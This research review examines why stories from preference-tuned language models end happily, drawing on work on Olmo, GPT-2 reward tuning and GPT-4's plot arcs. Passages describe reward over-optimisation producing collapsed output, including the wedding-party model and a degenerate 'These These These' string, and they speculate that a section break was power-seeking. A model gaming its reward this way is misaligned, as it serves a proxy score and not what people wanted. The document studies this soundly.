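# Positivity bias and steered endings in stories written by preference-tuned language models

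## Base models, tuned models and the stories they continue

Positivity bias in machine-written fiction is the tendency of a language model to write happier events and endings than some stated comparison text, such as stories by human writers. These models are usually trained in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, articles, forum posts and code. A model with no further training is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, partly by using people's judgements of which answers are better. Readers often complain that fiction by these tuned models is clichéd and formulaic, and several research groups have measured parts of the complaint. The cause is less clear. Training may have made a tuned model favour a certain ending and push its stories towards it,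 or the model may still be predicting text as before, but as if a gentler sort of writer were writing it.

A story might begin, "Ruth had not spoken to her brother for eleven years when the harbour master rang to say that his boat had come in." One writer might continue, "There was nobody aboard. In the cabin she found her letters, tied with string, none of them opened." Another might write, "He was sitting on the quay in a borrowed coat, and when he saw her he held up the letters, soft with rereading."

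The reunion and the empty boat both fit the opening. A good predictor should give each continuation the probability with which it follows such openings, regardless of which makes the better or kinder story. If seven in ten stories that start this way turn out badly, the boat should be empty in about seven of every ten samples. A model that reunited the siblings every time would be a poor predictor, even if most readers preferred that ending.

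### Predicting a text means inferring its writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far. Pre-training scores only the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the score for a word in a story does not depend on what happens later in the story.

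To predict well, however, a model has to infer what kind of writer produced the text. Suppose that half the writers who would open a story like Ruth's write literary fiction and end it bleakly 80 per cent of the time, while the other half write comfort fiction and end it bleakly 20 per cent of the time. Given only the opening, the chance of a bleak ending is 50 per cent. If the next sentence is about diesel and old rope, and literary writers are three times as likely to write it, the odds become three to one that the writer is literary. The chance of a bleak ending then rises to 65 per cent, although the sentence contains no hint of the brother's fate.

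The implicit author is the kind of writer that a predictive model infers in this way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term in *The Persona Selection Model* when discussing a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. He secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this, a model needs some representation of what Linda and David believe and want, and of the author telling the story.

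Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents by three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. A small neural network learned to predict the documents without labels showing who wrote them. Its samples read like the work of single authors, with 31 per cent fitting an A author, 33 per cent a B author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A documents, it produced A statements 89 per cent of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with a view of the toy world, since its samples contradict one another,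 but that it can act like an author who has one.

A case closer to positivity bias is a 2017 experiment, described by Andreas, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network separated favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. By holding that unit at its highest or lowest value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaint. Prediction alone can therefore teach a network to represent a writer's attitude, and a small internal change can make that attitude more or less favourable.

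Real models infer authors imperfectly. Andreas quotes a sample in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her. He also stresses that no author is fixed when a model starts to write. Each token it samples becomes part of the text and narrows the range of likely authors, so one chance sentence early in a story can set the direction of the rest.

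### What each stage of post-training rewards

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Their stated targets include mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, so any change in the model's fiction is probably a side effect.

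Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on the same prediction task with new material. Developers collect prompts with example answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the aim as teaching a model to follow instructions and format its responses well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate model to score them.

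Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a reward model. Developers train this model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right or that a program passes its tests. No such rule can grade the end of a story. But Ettinger and colleagues also included prompts whose answers no rule can verify, so a training stage called RLVR may still reward taste.

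SFT still trains a model to predict text, but on a narrower set of texts. DPO, RLHF and RLVR judge an answer as a whole, which changes what training can teach. In prediction, each word of Ruth's story is scored against a text that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, the story can get a single score at the end, and training then raises or lowers the probability of all the words that led there. If judges like the reunion, the borrowed coat becomes more probable too, as does any earlier sentence that made a reunion easier to reach. Training could therefore teach the model to choose words according to where they lead. It could also just shift the model towards writing like cheerful writers in general, since that would score about as well.

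Training on reward can also reduce variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a model trained on reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. If the reunion scores slightly higher than the empty boat, the best strategy is never to write the empty boat, however many writers would have chosen it. This is true even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The wedding-party model, described in the next section, is a well-known example of this loss of variety in stories.

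Developers who use RLHF therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. They call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, the best possible model keeps the base model's whole spread of texts but makes high-reward texts more likely and low-reward texts less likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

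If real training reached that optimum, a tuned model would arguably still be a predictive model, given some extra information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses this idea as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and gives reasons for caution. In practice, an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model often changes little compared with stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same distance from the base model, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the quality it is meant to measure. Results about scores also don't settle the hypothesis, which concerns how a tuned model generalises.

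### Three claims and two comparisons

People who discuss the fiction of tuned models often conflate the claims that its endings are happier, that it contains less conflict, and that it spells out its morals. A story can have any of these traits without the others. A rescue story can be full of conflict and end in joy, and a fable can end with the fox's death and still state its moral. Ruth's reunion with her brother is a happy ending whether or not they shout at each other on the quay first, and it has a stated moral only if the narrator adds that it is never too late to forgive.

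In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) continue human-written short stories, then labelled each sentence with its main emotion. During post-training, sentences of conflict became much rarer and neutral sentences more common, while the shares of sadness and warmth stayed fairly steady after SFT. This is good evidence for reduced conflict, but it does not show that the endings became happier, since a story can have less conflict and still end in loss. Emotion labels also cannot show whether a story states a moral. Li and colleagues treat over-explained themes as a separate finding, made in earlier research.

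Each claim also needs a comparison text. Comparison with human stories shows how far a model's fiction is from what people write, while comparison with the base model's stories shows what post-training changed. The two comparisons can give very different results. In continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, Li and colleagues found conflict in about 20 per cent of the human writers' sentences, about 47 per cent of the base model's and about 7.5 per cent of the final tuned model's. The tuned model is therefore about 12 percentage points below the human writers but almost 40 below its own base model. Li and colleagues suspect that the base model overdoes conflict because emotionally charged genres make up so much of the web.

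Comparing a tuned model only with human writers cannot show that tuning caused a difference, because the base model may already have differed from them. Human authors alternate between dwelling on a topic and jumping to another, and in the same experiment Li and colleagues measured how uneven these jumps were. The base model's jumps were 8 per cent less uneven than the human authors', and the final tuned model's were 22 per cent less uneven. More than a third of the tuned model's gap therefore existed before post-training.

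The gap between the tuned model and human writers also depends on which writers are chosen. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41 per cent of sentences in the *New Yorker* stories but only about 23 per cent in stories from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The tuned model's share was about 21 points lower than the magazine's and about 6 points lower than StoryStar's.

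Comparison with the base model has its own weaknesses. Li and colleagues gave the base model the bare text of each story but gave the tuned versions the text in a chat format with an instruction to continue, so the difference between the base and SFT models combines the effects of training and format. Some base models have also been trained on assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in a late phase of base training to prepare the model for later stages. A comparison that starts from such a model could miss part of the effect of instruction data on fiction.

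### Two readings of a happy ending

Suppose a tuned model reunites Ruth with her brother far more often than either human writers or its own base model. Two accounts of what the model is doing would fit this result.

On one account, a shifted author prior, the tuned model still predicts text but starts from a different mix of likely authors. If post-training cuts the share of literary writers in the arithmetic above from a half to a fifth, the forecast for a bleak ending drops from 50 to 32 per cent, although each kind of writer is as likely as before to write one. After a page of bleak prose, the literary writers regain their weight and a bleak ending becomes likely again. Marks and colleagues describe a general version of this account, in which each training example strengthens the hypotheses about the author that would have predicted it. They consider the strict form too strong for the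 evidence, partly because some internal features appear only in tuned models, and because a tuned model's preferences showed outside its replies to users in a coin-toss experiment.

On the other account, outcome steering, the model chooses its words because of the ending they lead to. This makes it an agent in the working sense that Marks and colleagues adopt, meaning that it has preferences about future states, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. They warn that no definition of agency is well established. In Ruth's story, the reunion would be the preferred state and the earlier details would be means to it. If the harbour master reported an empty boat, a steering model would find another way to reach the reunion, perhaps through a message from a hospital up the coast.

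A plot that looks planned does not settle which account is right, because human authors plan too. A model that predicts an author determined to reunite the siblings will introduce the borrowed coat early, just as Andreas's network wrote like a believer in A without being one. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they call narrative agency, where a model simulates a whole story with a direction of its own, and they regard its status as ambiguous. The accounts differ in that a predicted author's plans should change when the text points to a different author, whereas a preference that belongs to the model should persist.

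Marks and colleagues reason that a base model can already simulate many characters, and that the easiest way to satisfy post-training is to adapt one of them into the Assistant, the character that answers users. The traits of a warm and helpful Assistant might then appear in other text the model writes, including stories, an effect they call persona leakage. But they also note that networks starting from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so that kind of training can build goal-directed behaviour where there was none. They expect that far more post-training would give such behaviour more chances to arise in language models, but they are uncertain whether simulated characters will come to explain less of what assistants do. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company's summary of the theory for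 general readers, leaves open whether today's post-training already gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

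## Story continuations trained to be positive, and the wedding-party model

In a 2019 experiment, OpenAI researchers rewarded happiness directly, unlike the developers of Olmo 3, so the reward's effect on fiction is easier to interpret.

### A reward for "positive and happy"

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it further on BookCorpus, a dataset of books. Their resulting base model still only predicted text. They gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write the next 24, roughly a sentence or two. For each excerpt, a paid labeller read four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy". The researchers instructed labellers to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as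 strongly negative.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning on two million continuations to tune the language model for higher reward scores. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the tuned model about 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) from the base model. At that distance, a typical continuation by the tuned model was about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the base model, or about 1.5 times as probable per token over 24 tokens.

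In a test on 1,024 new excerpts, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the base model's 88 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of training judgements from 5,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference, so a few thousand were enough to change how the model continued passages from books. Labellers preferred a version tuned for vivid description to the base model 86 per cent of the time.

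Ziegler and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scores. The test used labellers from the same pool as the training data, so it shows that the model learned to please them, not that it writes well. The labellers also often disagreed. Two of them picked the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 62 per cent for two of the researchers.

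The printed samples show the change more clearly. In one excerpt, Ailia rises to face Gunnar in a hall with two hearths. The base model's continuations include a refusal to fight, a threat from a man called Bjorn and an interrupted apology. Somebody smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations, and in one of them Gunnar's "pretty, blue eyes" are full of contentment. In another excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the officer smiles at them in every tuned continuation. Seven of the nine tuned samples mention a smile, though nine is too few to measure variety.

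The researchers also trained a version with a different reward, a classifier that had learned to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews. In the scene in Gunnar's hall, this version produced the line "I love this whole room." Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time. Both rewards were meant to measure positivity, but each reflected the data it was trained on, and product reviews are a poor guide to what a happy scene in a saga should be like.

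The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a model for happiness makes its fiction happier than the base model's, but a 24-token continuation rarely reaches an ending, so the experiment cannot show how the reward affects endings.

### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper. Janus qualifies the retelling with the words "something like this". In this account, Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it.

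The plot usually turned towards a wedding in a way that made sense, but in at least one case the model stopped the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. Christiano said that the team had tried only openings from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, nobody at OpenAI had looked into the behaviour further. The set-up resembles the 2019 experiment, but janus does not say whether the model came from that project. There are no published samples or counts, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens.

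An accident that Ziegler and colleagues did publish makes the wedding-party story easier to believe. A programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the text that labellers would rate worst while still keeping it close to natural English. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only afterwards.

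In a comment under the post, Christiano suggested that the weddings appeared because the reward model was weak at judging sentiment and probably classified weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation of any story. He contrasted this with rewarding a model for answering a user's request, where the best answer depends on the request and the model has less incentive to give the same one every time.

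### How the penalty sets the strength of the tilt

The formula behind the KL penalty shows how one kind of training could produce both the smiling policeman and the inescapable wedding. Write x for a complete text, p₀(x) for the probability that the base model writes it, and π(x) for the probability that the tuned model does. The reward model gives the text a score r(x). Training with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

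J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

E means the average over texts written by the tuned model. KL(π ‖ p₀) is the average of log(π(x)/p₀(x)) over the same texts. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model is

π*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Their proof sets β to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents, includes a short proof for any β. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log Z + β log(π*(x)/p₀(x)). Putting that into the first expression turns it into

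J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best model.

Now suppose that the reward depends only on how a story ends, with every happy ending scoring r_H and every unhappy one r_U. For a given opening, the formula multiplies the probability of each happy continuation by exp(r_H/β) and of each unhappy one by exp(r_U/β), then divides both by the same constant. In the ratio of happy to unhappy endings the constant cancels, which leaves

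odds of a happy ending under π* = k × odds under the base model, with k = exp((r_H − r_U)/β)

The factor k does not depend on the opening, so it is the same for a comedy and a ghost story. This pattern is an outcome tilt, and a later section uses it to help distinguish outcome steering from a changed expectation of who is writing.

Suppose the base model would reunite Ruth with her brother in 55 per cent of its continuations and k is 4. The odds of a reunion rise from 55:45 to 220:45, or 83 per cent. If β is cut to a tenth of its value, the exponent becomes ten times as large and k becomes 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576. The table applies both values of k to openings of different moods.

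| Base model's chance of a happy ending | Chance when k = 4 | Unhappy endings when k = 4¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 1 in 9.4 million |
| 55% | 83% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 20% | 50% | 1 in 262,000 |
| 1% | 4% | 1 in 10,600 |

With the smaller factor, a story that starts grimly will usually still end grimly. With the larger factor, almost every story ends happily. Even an opening that leads to a happy ending once in a million tries with the base model would lead to one about half the time.

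The formula also gives the size of the effect on earlier sentences. Under π*, the probability of a sentence changes in proportion to the average value of exp(r/β) over the stories that could follow it. If an unhappy ending counts as 1 and a happy one as 4, the average after Ruth's opening is 2.65. If a sentence about the borrowed coat raises the base model's chance of a reunion to 90 per cent, the average after that sentence is 3.7, so the tuned model is 1.4 times as likely as the base model to write it. If "There was nobody aboard" lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the tuned model is half as likely as the base model to write it.

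A reward that scores all happy endings equally leaves the different kinds in the same proportions as in the base model. To get wedding parties every time, the reward model has to score weddings above other happy events, as Christiano suggested, but the gap can be small. Suppose one in 50 of the base model's happy endings is a wedding, and the extra score doubles the odds of a wedding at the original β. Weddings then make up about 4 per cent of happy endings, which few readers would notice. At a tenth of that β, the odds are multiplied by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, and weddings make up 95 per cent.

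The formula can also account for the section break. Two routes to an equally rewarded wedding keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. If a story about an air crash has hardly any natural path to a wedding, a break followed by a new story may be the more probable route, although both are rare. janus instead interpreted the break as a possible case of power-seeking, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. janus predicted that breaks would be more common when no short, plausible transition was available, and also in models optimized more strongly for the reward. The formula also implies the first prediction, but it implies the second only until nearly every story reaches a wedding. After that, optimizing more strongly (a smaller β) should not change how often the route includes a break, provided the reward depends only on the ending.

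As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and only the score matters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using the Amazon classifier as the reward. The model wrote the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", in response to a declaration of love, a quarrel about a dress and a question about an exploded aircraft. On average, the classifier rated its output 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. The wedding-party model still wrote readable stories, so it presumably fell somewhere between this extreme and the smiling-policeman example.

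Real training only approximates the formula. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same solution in 2019 and compared a smaller model with it, estimating the ideal by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the model's reward was well below the ideal, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make this estimate for models far from the base model, as a wedding-party model would be, because it would need too many samples.

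How far a model moves depends on more than β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, already includes a KL term that restrains each step. Christiano's team may have set the penalty too low or trained for too long, and janus does not say which. Korbak and colleagues add that their theory does not yet explain why average reward in real training runs rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance.

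### A correction about text-davinci-002

Most of *Mysteries of mode collapse* is about a different model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It gave almost the same answer each time it was asked "Are bugs real?", often assigning more than 99 per cent probability to each token. Its stories were repetitive too. janus tried to get it to write a comic story, in the clipped style of an internet forum, about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, but the narrator kept leaving soon after the start. When janus restarted from a slightly later point, the story ended in much the same way. janus remarked that the model behaved more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator of possible texts.

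janus had attributed all this to RLHF, and the post's original title said so. After publication, several sources whom janus considered credible said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction and changed the title. OpenAI's documentation later listed the model under supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model samples that labellers had given the top score of seven out of seven. janus kept the observations but conceded that some other training method could also cause mode collapse. The correction also weakens the case for a goal-directed agent, since janus had partly suspected training on outcomes because the behaviour looked so purposeful.

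Supervised training on top-rated samples can still tilt how a model's stories end. If labellers are four times as likely to give the top score to a happy story as to an unhappy one, the odds of a happy ending are four times as high in the selected stories as in the original samples. A model that learns to predict the selected stories will pick up this factor of 4, the same as in Ruth's example, without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues similarly treat filtering a model's outputs as another way to sample from a reweighted base model.

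### Does RLHF cause mode collapse?

In March 2023 a researcher at Conjecture, where janus had done the work for the original post, disputed the link between RLHF and mode collapse. The researcher gave prompts asking for a random number to the supervised model text-davinci-002, the RLHF model text-davinci-003 and their base model, and measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. The supervised model was strongly biased toward 97, but the RLHF model was not. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two. The researcher concluded that there was no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than supervised tuning, and noted that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy near the base model's.

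The same researcher gave the opening of the lawyer story to an older base model, davinci. The narrator left in six of ten attempts, and three others became repetitive. This suggests that the early exit may not come from tuning, although commenters pointed out that davinci is not the model OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A grandmaster playing a weak opponent has many equally good moves at each turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, a story could take many unpredictable turns on its way to the wedding party, so its next-token entropy might match or exceed that of an ordinary story. A graph of next-token entropy would then not show the collapse.

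The KL arithmetic supports Gwern. The smallest change that gives every story a particular ending has a KL distance of log(1/q), where q is the base model's probability of that ending. If the base model writes the ending once in a million stories, this is 13.8 nats, or about 0.014 nats per token for a 1,000-token story. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for only 24 tokens, about 30 times as much per token. Conjecture's point about the penalty is sound for entropy, but the penalty does little to protect endings. A limit of 10 nats per story would still let a model always reach an ending that its base model writes once in 22,000 stories.

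Gwern suggested measuring entropy over longer stretches, or representing each sample's meaning as a list of numbers and checking how tightly the samples cluster. The Conjecture researcher agreed that collapse was hard to measure, and had already tried the second method with OpenAI's tool but gave up because it placed similar samples far apart. The results on random numbers therefore don't show whether RLHF makes stories end alike. Researchers have since tested this more directly by measuring how predictable the endings are.

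## GPT-4's plots compared with film plots by human writers

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often plots by GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and plots of real films end well. The result describes only one version of GPT-4, from June 2023, though later papers often cite it as evidence about AI fiction in general.

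### Film plots in disguise

The researchers collected synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia and dropped the well-known films, using the length of the Wikipedia page as a rough guide to fame. This left 819 films, including *The Dark and the Wicked*, a horror film, and *Fair Play*, a thriller about a couple who work in finance. GPT-4 might still have recognised a film and repeated its plot, so the researchers reworded each title and opening situation and changed the names. They then gave GPT-4 the disguised title, the opening situation and the genre, and asked it for a synopsis about as long as the original. If GPT-4 still recognised some films, it would have copied their real endings, which probably made the two sets of plots look more alike than they should.

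Sixteen readers then labelled 440 of the synopses, with three of them reading each one. All of them had an English degree, were studying for one, or had experience of analysing stories. They trained for the task and took a qualifying test. The synopses averaged about 700 words and 38 sentences. For each synopsis, a reader chose the best-fitting story arc and marked the sentences where five turning points occurred.

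The readers agreed closely on where the turning points fell, with a correlation of 0.90. They agreed less on the arcs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Seven story arcs

A story arc traces the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut sketched several common arcs. In 2016 Reagan and colleagues looked for them statistically by tracking emotional words through 1,327 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg. They found six basic shapes, which *Three Stage Narrative Analysis; Plot-Sentiment Breakdown, Structure Learning and Concept Detection* (2025) lists. Tian and colleagues used these six and a longer version of one, Man in a Hole. The table gives the share of plots that followed each arc.

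| Arc | How the main character's fortunes move | Film plots | GPT-4's plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a Hole | Start high, fall into trouble, recover | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Double Man in a Hole | Fall and recover twice | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise again | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Rags to Riches | Start low and rise steadily | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Riches to Rags | Start high and fall steadily | 14.6% | 1.3% |
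| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall again | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Icarus | Rise, then fall sharply | 4.9% | 2.9% |

In Ruth's story, the news that her brother's boat has come in gives her hope. The plot would be Rags to Riches if they reunited and Icarus if the boat were empty.

Riches to Rags, Oedipus and Icarus, the arcs that end badly, together make up 29 per cent of the film plots and 6 per cent of GPT-4's. If about half of the 440 labelled plots were GPT-4's, about 13 of its plots ended badly, compared with more than 60 of the film plots. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the figure for a single arc can rest on very few plots. For example, GPT-4's 1.3 per cent for Riches to Rags would be about three plots.

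Most of the human writers' film plots also end well, but GPT-4's plots do so more often. The odds of a good ending are about 2.5 to 1 for the film plots and 16 to 1 for GPT-4's, which is about 6.5 times as high.

GPT-4's plots are also less varied, but far from the wedding-party extreme. Two film plots picked at random share an arc about 20 per cent of the time, and two GPT-4 plots about 33 per cent. An even spread over the seven arcs would give 14 per cent. Tian and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to use arcs with fewer changes of direction. By the definitions in the table, though, that difference is small, with an average of 1.5 changes in film plots and 1.3 in GPT-4's.

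The proportions among the happy plots are more informative, because a reward for happy endings alone would leave them unchanged. Among plots that end well, Rags to Riches accounts for 6 per cent of the films and 14 per cent of GPT-4's plots, while Double Man in a Hole accounts for 29 per cent of the films and 13 per cent of GPT-4's. If GPT-4's base model wrote plots in roughly the same proportions as film writers, training would also have had to reduce the number of setbacks. But nobody has published the base model's proportions, and some of the difference could come from the labelling. If GPT-4 dealt with a second setback in half a sentence, a reader might reasonably label the plot Man in a Hole instead of Double Man in a Hole.

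### Early climaxes and happier protagonists

The five turning points come from earlier work on film plots by Papalampidi and colleagues. An opportunity sets the story going, a change of plans defines or alters the main goal, and a point of no return commits the characters to it. A major setback puts the goal in doubt, and the climax resolves the central conflict. GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where the films did, but it placed the major setback and the climax clearly earlier. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to introduce these two events briefly and resolve them quickly, which left the plots flat.

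The researchers measured valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is) sentence by sentence. They had GPT-4 identify the main character, then give three adjectives for that character's feelings in each sentence. For a sentence in which Ruth finds her unopened letters, it might give "hurt", "bewildered" and "ashamed". The NRC VAD lexicon, a published dictionary, rates each adjective's valence and arousal from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the three adjectives' ratings to score the sentence. They then stretched each plot to the same length and averaged the curves, separately for the films and for GPT-4.

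GPT-4's protagonists felt more pleasant and less intense emotions than the films' protagonists did. Both gaps widened from the midpoint of the story to the end.

The widening valence gap cannot show whether GPT-4's happy endings are unusually happy, because each curve averages plots that end well with plots that end badly. Suppose that in both sets of plots the protagonist's final valence is 0.75 when the story ends well and 0.35 when it ends badly. With the shares in the table, the films would average 0.63 at the end and GPT-4's plots 0.73, even though the happy endings in both sets are equally happy. The early climax could widen the gap further, because a plot that resolves its conflict sooner spends more sentences on the contented aftermath. Comparing only the plots that end well would show whether GPT-4's happy endings are happier.

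The arousal result also needs careful interpretation, because Tian and colleagues treat arousal as a measure of suspense. Arousal here is the intensity of the character's feelings, which can differ from the suspense a reader feels. A character calmly making tea while a burglar climbs the stairs has low arousal, but the scene is very suspenseful.

GPT-4 also wrote half of the plots whose emotions it described. A tendency to choose slightly positive adjectives for every plot should not remove the gap between the two sets. But if GPT-4 describes plots more cheerfully when they are in its own phrasing than when a Wikipedia editor wrote them, the method produces part of the gap. People chose the arc labels, so the labels avoid this problem and are the study's best evidence that GPT-4's plots end more happily.

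### Asking for a different arc

Tian and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 wrote poor stories because it had trouble understanding them. To test this, they asked five models to find the turning points in a synopsis and compared the answers with the readers' labels. GPT-4 was correct 25 per cent of the time and people 47 per cent. For the climax alone, the figures were 25 and 50 per cent. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus each scored about 31 per cent overall. Telling the models the story's arc beforehand raised the average scores of only GPT-4 and Llama 3, by about two points each.

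These results suggest another explanation for the early climax. GPT-4 may misplace the climax because it lacks a firm grasp of what one is, rather than because of a preference for pleasant stories. This explains the missing sad endings less well, since a model can let the hero lose without being able to find the exact sentence of the climax.

The researchers then added the same concepts to the writing prompts. Including story arcs made the plots 45 per cent more diverse than plain prompts did, and including turning points raised suspense and engagement by 40 per cent. So at least part of the flatness was a default that a few lines of instruction could change.

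When asked for a particular arc, the model produced Icarus plots 67 per cent of the time and Oedipus plots 64 per cent of the time, but Riches to Rags and Cinderella plots only 33 per cent of the time each. These rates suggest that the model has more trouble with some shapes than others, whichever way they end. It produced Cinderella less reliably than Icarus and Oedipus, although Cinderella has a happy ending and they do not.

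This counts against a fixed drive towards happy endings like the wedding-party model's, but it does not rule out a weaker preference. If a request for an Icarus plot cut the base model's chance of a happy ending to 5 per cent, a model with an outcome tilt of k = 6.5 (the ratio of GPT-4's odds of a good ending to the films') would still end the story badly about three times in four. With k at 1,048,576, as in the stronger example in the last section, it would do so about once in 55,000 tries.

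A shifted author prior, too, predicts that the model will write a tragedy when told to, because the instruction would change its default prediction of a cheerful writer. Preference training also rewards a model for doing what the user asked, so an explicit instruction is a poor way to tell the two accounts apart. A better test would give the model an opening that hints at a sad ending without asking for one.

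### Where the happy endings came from

Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as "one possible explanation" for GPT-4's happier stories, because it may push a model towards a positive and helpful stance. The suggestion is reasonable, since OpenAI did use RLHF on GPT-4, but the experiment did not test it. Many writers nonetheless take the study to show that RLHF makes stories happier.

The main gap in this comparison is that it doesn't include GPT-4's base model. The base model could already have written happier plots than the films, if cheerful summaries are common on the web. It could also have written grimmer ones, in which case post-training made GPT-4's plots happier by more than the difference in the table. Even with a base model, the comparison would not show whether RLHF was responsible, because SFT comes first and can also tilt endings.

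The task itself may also favour happy endings. GPT-4 was answering a user's request for a complete synopsis, so it was writing as the Assistant, and any warmth in that character could easily carry over into the plot. The prompt included a title, a situation and a genre, but no passage of a human author's prose. A horror label is some evidence of how the story might end, but it reveals much less about the writer than a page of bleak narration would. Experiments in which a base model and its tuned versions continue the same human-written story avoid both problems, and a later section covers the one that used OLMo.

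The comparison also depends on the choice of films. Wikipedia editors wrote the summaries, which cover only films that somebody paid to make, and the sample leaves out famous films. A set of popular family films would presumably have fewer tragic plots and make GPT-4 look closer to human writers, while a set of literary short stories might do the opposite. The 29 per cent figure comes from obscure recent films, so it is a poor estimate of how often human fiction in general ends badly.

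A direct fix would be to give the same 819 openings to an open base model and each of its tuned versions, with a few sample synopses in the prompt to show the base model what to write. Readers could then label the arcs without knowing where each plot came from.

### The result in 2026

Writers still use these results to describe current AI fiction. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay on why models struggle with fiction, cites the finding that GPT-4's plots were "homogeneously positive" to support a claim about AI systems generally. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, uses the same results to describe machine-written stories as high in valence and low in arousal.

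Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-arc count on a model from 2025 or 2026. The survey mentions one related result from this year, in which ChatGPT and Gemini defaulted to a positive hero's journey in stories about noncitizens. That result covers a single subject, on which developers may have trained their models to be especially careful.

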